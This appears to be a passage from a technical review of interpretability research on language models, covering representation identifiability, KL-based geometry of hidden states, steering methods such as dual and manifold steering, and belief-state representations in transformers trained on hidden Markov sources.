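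This matters for distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually by minimizing KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues compared this objective with matching the logits directly, on a synthetic task with seven labels and on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Task | Student's objective | Student's accuracy | Canonical correlation with teacher |
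|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic | Squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 0.493 | 0.763 |

On a third dataset, of bird images, they trained the teacher so that a linear probe could read off attributes such as crest colour. Probes on the KL students barely beat chance (about 3%), even though these students classified the birds more accurately than the other students did. Probes on students that matched the teacher's logits by absolute difference came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy.

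On the synthetic and bird data, the students trained to match logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained on KL divergence. Some of the gap may therefore come from how well each objective trains, rather than from a small KL divergence allowing different representations. All three tasks are classification with at most 100 labels, so they don't show how large the effect is in language models.

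The value of the loss is even weaker evidence about representations than the KL divergence between two models. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that if a model's predictions do not determine some property of its representation, the value of its loss cannot determine it either. A near-optimal loss may not even guarantee the right distribution. In *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, Cai and Shi (2026) study models that learn to fill in hidden parts of a text. If the visible part always makes clear whether the text is code or prose, a model can get the overall proportion of code badly wrong with almost no increase in loss.

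### Which linear properties equivalent models share

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the exact theorem that needs neither the diversity condition nor equal widths. They separate the part of h that affects the logits from the part that does not. Two models have identical outputs if and only if an invertible linear map connects the parts that affect the logits, and a matching map connects the corresponding parts of the unembedding vectors. The remaining parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

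Suppose we add a third coordinate to the toy model's hidden state, and every unembedding vector is zero in that coordinate. The new coordinate could record whether the text is in French, or the square of the first coordinate, without changing any output probability. Something similar could happen in a transformer, because the residual stream at each position also carries information for attention blocks at later positions, and the last layer need not remove it.

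With this result, Marconato and colleagues can tell which linear properties are facts about the outputs. Take the claim that the unembedding vectors satisfy w_easy − w_easiest ∥ w_lucky − w_luckiest, where ∥ means "is parallel to". Within the part that affects the logits, this holds if and only if there is a constant β such that, in every context,

log(p_easy / p_easiest) = β log(p_lucky / p_luckiest)

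Any two models with the same outputs therefore agree on whether exact parallelism holds. This is a strict condition, since a text about an exam would have to change both ratios together, so we should expect it to hold only approximately.

Their main result concerns questions about a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents this question linearly if, along the directions that separate the possible answers, its hidden state after the text and question is a fixed linear function of its hidden state after the text alone, plus a constant vector. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are then also linear in the hidden state after the text alone, so a linear probe on that state could predict the model's answer exactly without anyone asking the question. If one model represents a question linearly within the part of its representation that affects the logits, so does every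 model with the same outputs.

If a model represented every possible continuation linearly, across all the directions that affect the logits, the table of histories and futures that Golowich and colleagues measured would have rank at most D + 1. In real models, the table's singular values fall too slowly for this to hold exactly, so it is at best an approximation.

The "all or none" result does not determine which of the two holds for a given concept. The theorem also assumes that the models share a vocabulary and have exactly the same output distributions, and Marconato and colleagues give reasons why training would not produce such a match even with unlimited data. A fixed width limits the distributions a model can express, and the softmax assigns nonzero probability to every sequence, including those that never occur.

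They also point out that the theorem does not explain why researchers often see parallel lines when plotting the few directions along which hidden states vary most. The theorem allows large differences in the unconstrained part of the representation, and such differences would disrupt this pattern. Real models must therefore satisfy some further constraint. The diversity condition may happen to hold, or training may favour some of the equivalent solutions over others.

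### From equal representations to real concepts

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data.

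Liu and colleagues aim for the second kind. They model text as the product of hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, each with a finite number of possible values. Let ℓ(x) be the list of log-probabilities, given the text x, of every possible combination of concept values. Their theorem is that

h(x) ≈ B ℓ(x) + c

for some fixed matrix B and vector c. It rests on these assumptions:

- Once the concepts are known, the next token does not depend on the text so far.
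- The trained model gives exactly the true next-token probabilities.
- The unembedding vectors meet the diversity condition.
- The text and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- For the tokens in the proof, swapping one for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not one also knows the text.

The theorem depends heavily on the first assumption. Letting the "concepts" include every detail of the text always makes it true, but then they are no longer concepts that a person would recognise. The last assumption is in tension with the aim of the theorem, because the entries of B come from the same differences between tokens that must be small.

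The formula also cannot be inverted to recover ℓ(x) from h. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, while h has a few thousand coordinates, so very different values of ℓ(x) can produce the same h. To explain why differences between hidden states isolate a single concept, Liu and colleagues also assume that the text alone nearly determines all the concepts. They report results consistent with the theory on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models. The theorem is best read as showing that next-token prediction can produce linear concepts under stated conditions. It does not establish whether natural text meets those conditions.

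### Below the final layer

The exact theorem and its extensions to approximate agreement concern the output layer's input vector. Most probing and steering is done on earlier layers, where the first step of the proof fails because the logits are not inner products with the hidden state. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues described the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

Nelson and colleagues have since proved that the states at a given point in a network approximately agree between optimal runs, up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift. The result holds if the layers above that point never stretch or shrink small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L, and if training fixes the final output of those layers. The error is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is already 0.14 when L is 0.01. Language models are unlikely to have a small L, because two texts can have the same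 next-token probabilities and differ in every other respect, so the upper layers have to bring distant states together. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test, but note that some common training techniques push networks towards it.

Nelson and colleagues also measured how well the representations of separately trained models line up. For two training runs of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the best linear map left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the space the representations occupy. The best rotation with uniform scaling left 15%, and the best reordering of coordinates left 22%. They describe the linear fit as excellent, but the error for a pair of image models was only about 4%. The two language models therefore have similar representations, but no linear map removes the sizeable difference that remains.

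The architecture leaves far less freedom inside a feed-forward block than at the output. The block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron. If the nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees, applying the function and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the neurons before the function and back afterward therefore changes what the block computes, while reordering them and then restoring the order does not. The neurons form a preferred set of axes, which the final hidden state lacks in the theorem.

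A preferred set of axes is not necessarily understandable. Networks with identical outputs can also have different neurons, because replacing any neuron with two half-strength copies does not change what the network computes.

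## Measuring distance between hidden states by the predictions they produce

In the toy model, moving the final hidden state from (1, 0) to (2, 0) changes the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.21. Moving it the same Euclidean distance from (5, 0) to (6, 0) changes them by only 0.00005, because token A already has almost all the probability there. Researchers routinely compare hidden states by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity, and set the strength of a steering vector by its length, but none of these measures has to correspond to a difference in output. The linear ambiguity of representations implies that two models with identical outputs can have different values for all three.

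### An inner product built from the vocabulary

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed an early formal repair. It treats a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same, such as whether a word refers to a man or a woman. Such a concept has two directions. The first, g, is the direction shared by the unembedding differences w_queen − w_king, w_woman − w_man and others of this kind, if they are all parallel. The second, v, is the difference between the hidden state after "She is the monarch of England" and the hidden state after "He is the monarch of England".

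The inner product h·g measures gender. It is proportional to the log-odds of "queen" against "king", because log(p_j / p_k) = h·(w_j − w_k). Steering adds v to h, which should raise those log-odds without changing unrelated ones. So v·g′ must be zero for the direction g′ of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as English versus French.

Suppose there is an inner product gᵀMg′ that is zero for every pair of independent concepts. Then Mg has exactly the property that v needs, so multiplying by M turns a measuring direction into a steering direction. Park and colleagues call this a causal inner product. To find M, they assume that if one draws a word uniformly from the vocabulary, learning that it is French reveals nothing about its gender. One solution is then

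M = Cov(w)⁻¹

where Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The assumption leaves D numbers in M undetermined. They had no principle for choosing these and set them all to 1.

They tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. Adding a multiple of v to the hidden state after "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

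The orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that it appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Using Cov(w)⁻¹ amounts to stretching the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. The steering result has the same weakness, because the effect of v on any log-odds at the final layer is also an inner product. It is more informative that related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not orthogonal.

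No fixed inner product can solve the problem in the toy model, because the two moves are the same vector and so get the same length. The measure has to depend on h.

### KL divergence as a geometry

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, derive such a measure from the softmax formula. Let F(h) = log Σ_j exp(h·w_j), the log of the softmax denominator, or log-normaliser. Then log p(y) = h·w_y − F(h), and substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

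KL(p_h‖p_h′) = F(h′) − F(h) − μ(h)·(h′ − h), with μ(h) = Σ_y p(y) w_y

The vector μ(h) is the average unembedding vector, which also appears in the gradient of the loss, and it equals the gradient of F at h. The right-hand side is therefore the height of F at h′ above the plane tangent to F at h, which is called the Bregman divergence of F. Around (5, 0) in the toy model, F stays close to its tangent plane, so moves there produce almost no divergence.

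For a small move δ, the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀ Cov_h(w) δ, where Cov_h(w) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. This covariance is also called the Fisher information. At the toy model's starting point, a small push along the first coordinate produces seven times as much divergence as an equal push along the second. The causal inner product uses the same covariance with all tokens weighted equally, which is the value of Cov_h(w) at h = 0.

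A distance based on predictions doesn't depend on a model's coordinates, so it can compare models of different widths. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) used a related distance to rank pairs of texts from near to far in ten models. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 between models, compared with 0.62 when the pairs were ranked by the distance between hidden states in the middle layers. Much of that agreement is expected, since models that predict the same language well must give similar probabilities.

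#### Two kinds of straight line

If the unembedding vectors satisfy the diversity condition, h and μ determine each other. Each distribution then has two sets of coordinates, h and μ, and a straight line in one is usually curved in the other.

A straight line between two hidden states averages their logits. The distribution at its midpoint is the geometric mean of the two end distributions, rescaled to sum to one, and an output does well there only if both ends give it a reasonable probability. Park and colleagues compare this to AND. A straight line between two values of μ behaves like OR, because it corresponds to mixing the two distributions, and an output does well if either end favours it. (When D is small, the softmax layer may be unable to produce the exact mixture. The line then gives the distribution closest to it in KL divergence.)

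Their example uses MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. The caption's vector acts as h and each candidate image's vector acts as a w_y. Suppose that the caption "a black dog" gives a probability of 0.90 to a picture of a black dog, 0.01 to a white dog and 0.09 to a black-and-white dog, and that "a white dog" swaps the first two numbers. Halfway between the two captions in h, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. Halfway between them in μ, they are 0.455, 0.455 and 0.09. In MetaCLIP-2 itself, the black-and-white dog was also much more likely at the midpoint in h than at either end. In the language model Gemma-3-4B, moving along the line in h from a context where "Paris" fitted to one where "Berlin" fitted gave more probability to words that fitted both, such as "the".

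AND can apply to concepts as well as distributions. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026), each attribute marks off half of the space, and a concept with several attributes occupies the region where those halves overlap.

### Dual steering

A linear probe β on the final hidden state h gives a concept's log-odds as β·h + b. A common way to strengthen the concept is to add a multiple of β to h. Park and colleagues object that this confuses two spaces. The vector β multiplies h much as a price per kilogram multiplies a weight, and it makes no sense to add a price per kilogram to a weight. Probes and steering vectors also transform differently under a change of coordinates, so the effect of adding β to h depends on the coordinates.

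Adding β to μ avoids this problem, since μ is an average of unembedding vectors, which transform as probes do. This is dual steering:

μ(h_t) = μ(h_0) + tβ

In the toy model, let the concept be B as opposed to A, so that β = w_B − w_A. Adding tβ to μ moves a probability of t from A to B and leaves C unchanged, so the probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 when A and B are equally likely. Moving h along β until A and B are equally likely gives 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 instead, which makes the unrelated token C five times as likely. The dual path moves h almost twice as far in Euclidean distance but changes the predictions less (a KL divergence of 0.31 against 0.44).

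The theorem behind the method has two parts. The first concerns the hidden states with a given probe score, β·h = c. If one of them minimizes KL(p_{h_0}‖p_h), so that its predictions are closest to the original ones, then it satisfies the dual steering equation for some t. The proof uses the Bregman formula, which gives the gradient of this divergence with respect to h as μ(h) − μ(h_0). At a minimum on the flat surface β·h = c, the gradient must be perpendicular to the surface, and so parallel to β.

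The second part is about side effects, and it needs two assumptions. The probe must be valid, meaning that β·h + b gives the concept's true log-odds at every h and not only for texts like those in its training data. The distributions must also be concept-factorizable. To define this, Park and colleagues divide the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral words, such as "friend". A distribution is concept-factorizable if the odds between the two members are the same in every pair. The divergence then splits in two:

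total change = (original probability of all pairs) × (change in the concept) + (change in everything else)

Both factors of the first term are the same for every state with a given probe score, so among those states, the one with the smallest total change also has the smallest change in everything else.

Real text often violates the second assumption. For example, a passage about a particular monarch can favour "queen" over "king" without favouring "mother" over "father". The first assumption also failed in the tests, where states on the dual path usually had lower log-odds for the concept than natural texts with the same probe score.

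#### Tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B on concepts that included three verb endings and English versus French, using more than 300 word pairs. From 10,000 web texts, they selected contexts in which the three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They then steered until the concept's probability reached 0.9999. For MetaCLIP-2, they used pictures of coloured shapes and photographs of objects.

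Both methods reached the target, but dual steering kept more of the probability on the word pairs along the way and changed the probabilities and ranking of everything else less. The paper shows these results as curves, without overall averages. In one Gemma context, which ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering towards the third person moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while adding the probe to h moved much of it to the word "to". When the researchers steered MetaCLIP-2 from cat to dog by adding the probe to h, the top result partway through was a picture of a cat and a dog together, as the AND behaviour of straight lines in h would suggest.

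Adding a vector to h worked better when the vector was the difference between two groups' average hidden states. For several concepts, adding this difference kept the total probability of the pairs steady, though the ranking of other outputs could still change a lot. The difference belongs to the space of hidden states, so the objection about confusing spaces does not apply. Many popular steering methods use such vectors.

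Dual steering is also difficult in practice when the model is nearly certain of "father", because Cov_h(w) is then close to zero in the direction from "father" to "mother" and the equation for the next step has no usable solution. Park and colleagues add 0.005 times the identity matrix to the covariance, which fixes the problem but makes the path depend partly on the coordinates again.

### Straight pushes and curved paths

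Researchers mostly steer below the final layer, where the algebra does not guarantee any particular effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, nevertheless found a simple law there. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, some of which would suit a psychopath or a narcissist. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 example answers in character. They also added m times a steering vector to the hidden state at one layer. The log-odds of an answer in character closely followed

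log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and a, b, γ and α are fitted constants. A unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds however many examples came before. While the answer is still unlikely, its log-probability rises linearly too, because the two quantities are then almost equal. The probability itself follows an S-shaped curve. An increase of 2 in the log-odds takes it from 0.27 to 0.73 in the middle of the curve, but only from 0.002 to 0.018 near the bottom.

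Across five personas, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian reasoning, in which steering changes the model's prior belief in a persona and examples supply evidence. But any mechanism that adds to the log-odds would fit equally well, so the fit does not establish that the model reasons this way.

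The law held only for m between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than single responses.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values have an order, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. They fitted a second curve to the model's output distributions. This curve is also a loop, because the days next to the answer get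 most of the remaining probability.

They then replaced the model's hidden state with a series of 50 states between two answers, either on a straight line or on the fitted curve. Probability moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped from the first day to the last along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day. The table gives the correlation of distances between hidden states with distances along the output curve, and each steering path's total deviation from that curve.

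| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the output curve and searched for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, the curve through the natural states matched the states they found with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The match is only partial, and the search covered just 32 of the directions along which natural states vary most, so quite different hidden states might produce the same outputs.

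The pattern also appears without an order learned in training. When the model was given a random walk over arbitrary words arranged in a 5 × 5 grid, its hidden states formed a surface that matched the grid. Moving along one axis of the surface shifted the predictions along one axis of the grid and barely changed them along the other.

These findings are compatible with the log-odds law. Pushing a hidden state in a straight line from Tuesday to Friday can raise the odds of Friday against Tuesday at a steady rate without ever making Wednesday likely. The findings are harder to reconcile with dual steering. A straight line in μ from Tuesday's distribution to Friday's mixes the two, so it also skips Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues count that jump as a failure, but Park and colleagues want it when they turn "father" into "mother". Staying close to the original predictions and staying close to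 natural ones are different goals, and which one matters depends on whether the values in between are meaningful.

Manifold steering also requires more prior knowledge, because one has to know the concept's values and their order to fit the curve. In the language tasks, those values were the outputs themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, which affect whole passages of text.

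### Below the output layer

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the KL measure to intermediate layers. Let J be the Jacobian of the map from a hidden state at some layer to the final hidden state. A small push δ at that layer moves h by about Jδ, so the change in predictions is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = Jᵀ Cov_h(w) J

A probe β on the final hidden state becomes Jᵀβ at the earlier layer. Among the shifts at that layer that change the probe's score by a given amount, the one that changes the output least is proportional to G⁻¹Jᵀβ, or to a close equivalent when G has no inverse.

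The approximation is accurate for small changes to a hidden state. Picozzi compared predicted and measured divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. Euclidean distance is a poor substitute. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) cites a measurement in GPT-2 in which G differed from the Euclidean measure by more than 97%, and only a few percent of the dimensions had much effect on the output.

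Wang and colleagues compared their method on three verb endings with several other steering methods that produced the same change in the concept. The table gives the median ratio of each other method's side effects to those of their method, and how often their method had smaller side effects. The "flat" method is the same as theirs but uses Euclidean distance instead of G. The "mean difference" method adds the difference between two groups' average hidden states. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

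| Model | Flat: ratio | Flat: wins | Mean difference: ratio | Mean difference: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.30 | 80% | 1.42 | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.79 | 70% | 2.22 | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.45 | 87% | 1.77 | 71% |

The measure therefore helps on average, but a simple mean difference still did better in about three cases out of ten. Part of the reason may be that G is nearly singular. Wang and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix to G before inverting it, as Park and colleagues did at the output. Picozzi found that a change of coordinates leaves the direction of such a step unchanged if one transforms the added matrix too, but shifts it substantially if one resets the added matrix to the identity.

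The theorem for intermediate layers is also weaker than the one for the output, because it covers only small steps and a large change takes many of them. At the output, F is convex, so a state that satisfies the dual steering equation is the closest to the original state among those with the same probe score. The nonlinear layers in between remove this convexity, and no one has proved that a series of locally optimal steps at an earlier layer ends at or even near the best state.

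G also measures only changes in the next-token distribution at a single position. Attention blocks at later positions also use the intermediate states from that position, so a change to a hidden state that G measures as zero can still alter the rest of the text.

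## Models trained on data with a known source

The measure G leaves out anything in a hidden state that matters only for later tokens. To work out what a hidden state should contain for predicting those tokens, researchers need to know what information an ideal predictor would keep, and nobody knows this for natural text. They therefore train small models on sequences from a source they wrote themselves, so that they can calculate this information at each point and look for it in the network.

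### Belief states

The source is usually a hidden Markov model. At each step it is in one of a few states, emits a token with probabilities that depend on that state, and may then move to another state. The predictor sees only the tokens. (Textbooks call these hidden states, but "source states" avoids confusion with the vectors inside the network.)

Suppose there are two source states and two tokens, a and b. Token a has probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and after each token the source switches state with probability 0.1. A predictor starts with even odds and sees an a. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 rises to

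0.5·0.9 / (0.5·0.9 + 0.5·0.2) ≈ 0.82

The source may have switched states since then, which lowers the probability of state 1 to 0.82·0.9 + 0.18·0.1, or about 0.75. The next token is then another a with probability 0.73. If it is b instead, the belief in state 1 falls to 0.32. If the same two tokens come in the opposite order, the belief is 0.51, because older evidence counts for less once the source has had time to switch.

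The pair (0.75, 0.25) is the belief state after one a. For any hidden Markov model, the update after a token x is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

where η is the belief state as a row of probabilities, and **1** is a column of ones. The entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. In the example, T^(a) has the rows (0.81, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.18). Two contexts with the same belief state have the same probabilities for every possible continuation, so an ideal predictor can forget everything else about the past. (The d numbers in Golowich and colleagues' theorem on whole continuations play the same role.)

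A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the relevant information. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) use this idea to develop a theory of what a model's representations should contain. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the summary is equivalent to the mean and spread of the draws so far. For data from a hidden Markov model, it is the belief state, and for data from one of a fixed list of sources, it is the probability of each source.

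Simple probes recovered the expected summaries from three-layer transformers trained on all three kinds of data. On sequences from a source with four states and 64 tokens, a probe recovered the belief about the upcoming state with 91% accuracy. A probe on the vector one token later recovered that same belief, by then outdated, with only 67% accuracy. In the normal-distribution task, a probe accurately recovered the summary of all ten draws from the vector after the tenth, but could not reconstruct the first nine numbers, although the vector's 128 coordinates had ample room to store them.

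These results are consistent with a network that summarises rather than memorises. But the theory only requires the summary to be sufficient for predicting the next token, which can take much less information than a belief state contains.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made the stronger prediction that a transformer trained on such data would hold the full belief state in its residual stream, and that the same linear map would recover it for every context.

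The main test used a source called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. The source stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each state has a most likely token, which it emits with probability 0.85. A belief state is then three probabilities that sum to one, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. Each new token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted one near a corner. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the set of all reachable belief states is a fractal. This fractal is not visible in the training data, which consists of strings like ABBAC.

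After training a four-layer transformer of width 64 on these strings, Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the last layer's residual stream to the correct belief states. The mapped points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0003 to 0.0004, which is a typical error of about 0.02. They ran several controls:

- The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the error fell along with the loss.
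- A map fitted on 20% of the contexts worked about as well on the other 80%.
- When they shuffled the belief states among the contexts, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so a regression cannot draw the fractal out of arbitrary vectors.

The controls rule out an artefact of the fitting, but the network might still represent only its next-token probabilities. In Mess3, the probability of each token is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the state that favours it, so any representation that encodes accurate next-token probabilities also encodes the belief state.

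The output layer alone can make the encoding nearly linear. In the two-state example, the log-odds of a against b are an exact linear function of h and always lie between −0.95 and 1.47. Over that range, belief is so close to linear in the log-odds that a linear probe on h would be right to within 0.02. Every perfect predictor would therefore pass the test, whatever its layers computed. The logits alone would do less well on Mess3, where a linear map that is exact at the corners and centre of the triangle is off by 0.14 halfway along an edge. The trained network's smaller error suggests that its residual stream encodes the belief more linearly than the logits require. However, that error is an average and 0.14 is a worst case, so the two are not directly comparable.

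#### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

A better test needs different beliefs that give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues used a source that emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Certainty that the first bit of a triple was 0 and certainty that it was 1 are different beliefs, but both give the second bit even odds. The two beliefs lead to different predictions once the second bit is seen. If it is 0, for example, the third bit must equal the first.

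This source has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. A linear map recovered their arrangement from the trained transformer, so the network represented differences between states that were not needed to predict the next token. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 when matched against distances between next-token distributions.

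The recovery failed from every single layer, including the last, and worked only when they joined the vectors from all the layers into one. The failure at the last layer is unsurprising, since the output layer needs only the next-token probabilities, but joining the layers weakens the evidence. The joined vector has at least 256 coordinates, and there are at most 2,046 different strings of one to ten bits, so the regression could fit well merely because it has many inputs. The held-out and shuffling controls they describe are for Mess3, not this source. The error did fall with the loss on this source, which is some evidence against that explanation, since a regression that fits well only because of its many inputs should fit an untrained network just as well.

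*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) compares linear probes against stronger baselines. Its data sources include a three-state chain in which two states strongly favour different symbols and the third emits both equally often. Assigning equal probability to the first two states gives the same next-token probabilities as being certain of the third, so those probabilities don't fully determine the belief about the state. Transformers and recurrent networks came within 0.0005 nats of the best possible loss on this kind of data. Linear probes recovered the belief state better from these networks than from an untrained network or from the last eight tokens.

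*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sorted the hidden states of small transformers into clusters and tested whether movement between clusters followed the transitions of a four-state source. It did, but when the tokens made the source state easy to guess, an untrained transformer also passed, because hidden states computed with random weights already carry a good deal of information about recent tokens. Such tests are therefore more informative with an untrained baseline. The paper also reproduced the finding that probes can recover belief states, but found no support for the idea that the network has literal discrete states.

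### What optimal prediction does not dictate

Shai and colleagues argue that a network trained only to predict the next token keeps information that the next token does not need because that information may change the right prediction later. A model that discards it will eventually have higher loss. For a recurrent network, this argument is a proof, because the network's state is its only memory and it cannot recover what it discards.

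A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so it could recompute the first bit of a triple whenever needed. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a model can predict the next token exactly even if the vector entering its output layer is not a belief state. Training on several future tokens at once does not guarantee one either. Shai and colleagues accordingly hypothesize only that the belief should be present across all layers at a position.

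Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second training objective to next-token prediction. A small extra network predicts the next hidden state from the current one, h, and the next token. If its predictions are correct and the output layer gives the right next-token probabilities, then h must be a belief state, because h alone is enough to compute the distribution of the next token, choose a token, compute the next h, and continue to the end of the sequence. Their models had more compact representations and planned better than models trained with the standard objective alone, which is some evidence that ordinary training does not produce compact belief states on harder tasks.

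Optimal prediction does not require a linear code either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights a person chose by hand. It predicts the random-bit source perfectly, but no linear map recovers its beliefs. Linear recovery is therefore a fact about what gradient descent finds, and the theory of ideal prediction cannot explain it. (How the loss at later positions shapes earlier states is a question about gradients.)

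### How attention approximates the update

Belief updating is sequential, because each step starts from the result of the one before. An attention head handles all positions at once and can only add up one vector from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best such sum would be. Their answer treats each token as if it were the only evidence:

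r_d = π + Σ_s [Pr(S_d | x_s) − π]

Here π is the belief before any tokens, S_d is the source state after d tokens, and x_s is the token at position s. Each term is the shift that x_s alone would cause by position d.

In the two-state example, one *a* shifts the belief in state 1 by +0.25, and one *b* shifts it by −0.31. Each further step multiplies the shift by 0.8, because the state may have switched, which pulls the belief back towards even odds. The table compares the sum with the exact belief in state 1.

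| Context | Exact belief | Sum of separate shifts |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| ba | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| aa | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| aaa | 0.87 | 1.12 |

The sum overcounts repeated evidence. With three a's it exceeds 1 and is no longer a probability, so something after the attention block has to correct it.

The factor 0.8 is an eigenvalue of the matrix of switching probabilities. For Mess3 the corresponding factor is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. If attention computes the sum, several things should follow:

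- The attention that a position pays to a token n places back should shrink as (1 − 3x)^n, whatever the token is. With x = 0.15, each step back multiplies it by 0.55.
- The vectors that the head adds for the same token should be parallel at every position, and those for the three tokens should point towards the three corners of the triangle.
- The vector that the network looks up for each token should be parallel to them as well.

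One-layer transformers matched the theory except in the size of the first two looked-up vectors. Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the decay of attention before they derived the formula for it, so that match is not strictly a prediction. The relations between the vectors then followed from the theory.

When x > 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the same token should shift the belief in opposite directions depending on whether it lies an odd or an even number of steps back. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this pattern. Transformers with one head did predict worse on such data. With a second head, they reached the expected solution, in which the two heads contribute with opposite signs.

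After the attention block, the hidden states form a fractal that differs from that of the true belief states. The formula predicts this fractal's shape well when the probability that a state emits its associated token is between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less well outside that range. The feed-forward block then bends the fractal into the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for the bending, and the details of their account of attention no longer hold if the first layer has many heads.

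### Several sources at once

A language has an enormous number of possible source states, far more than D. The 2024 paper suggested that a model needs about as many dimensions as its source has states to reach the minimum loss, which would rule out belief states as an account of language models. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose that a model can avoid this problem if the world consists of parts, by holding a separate belief about each.

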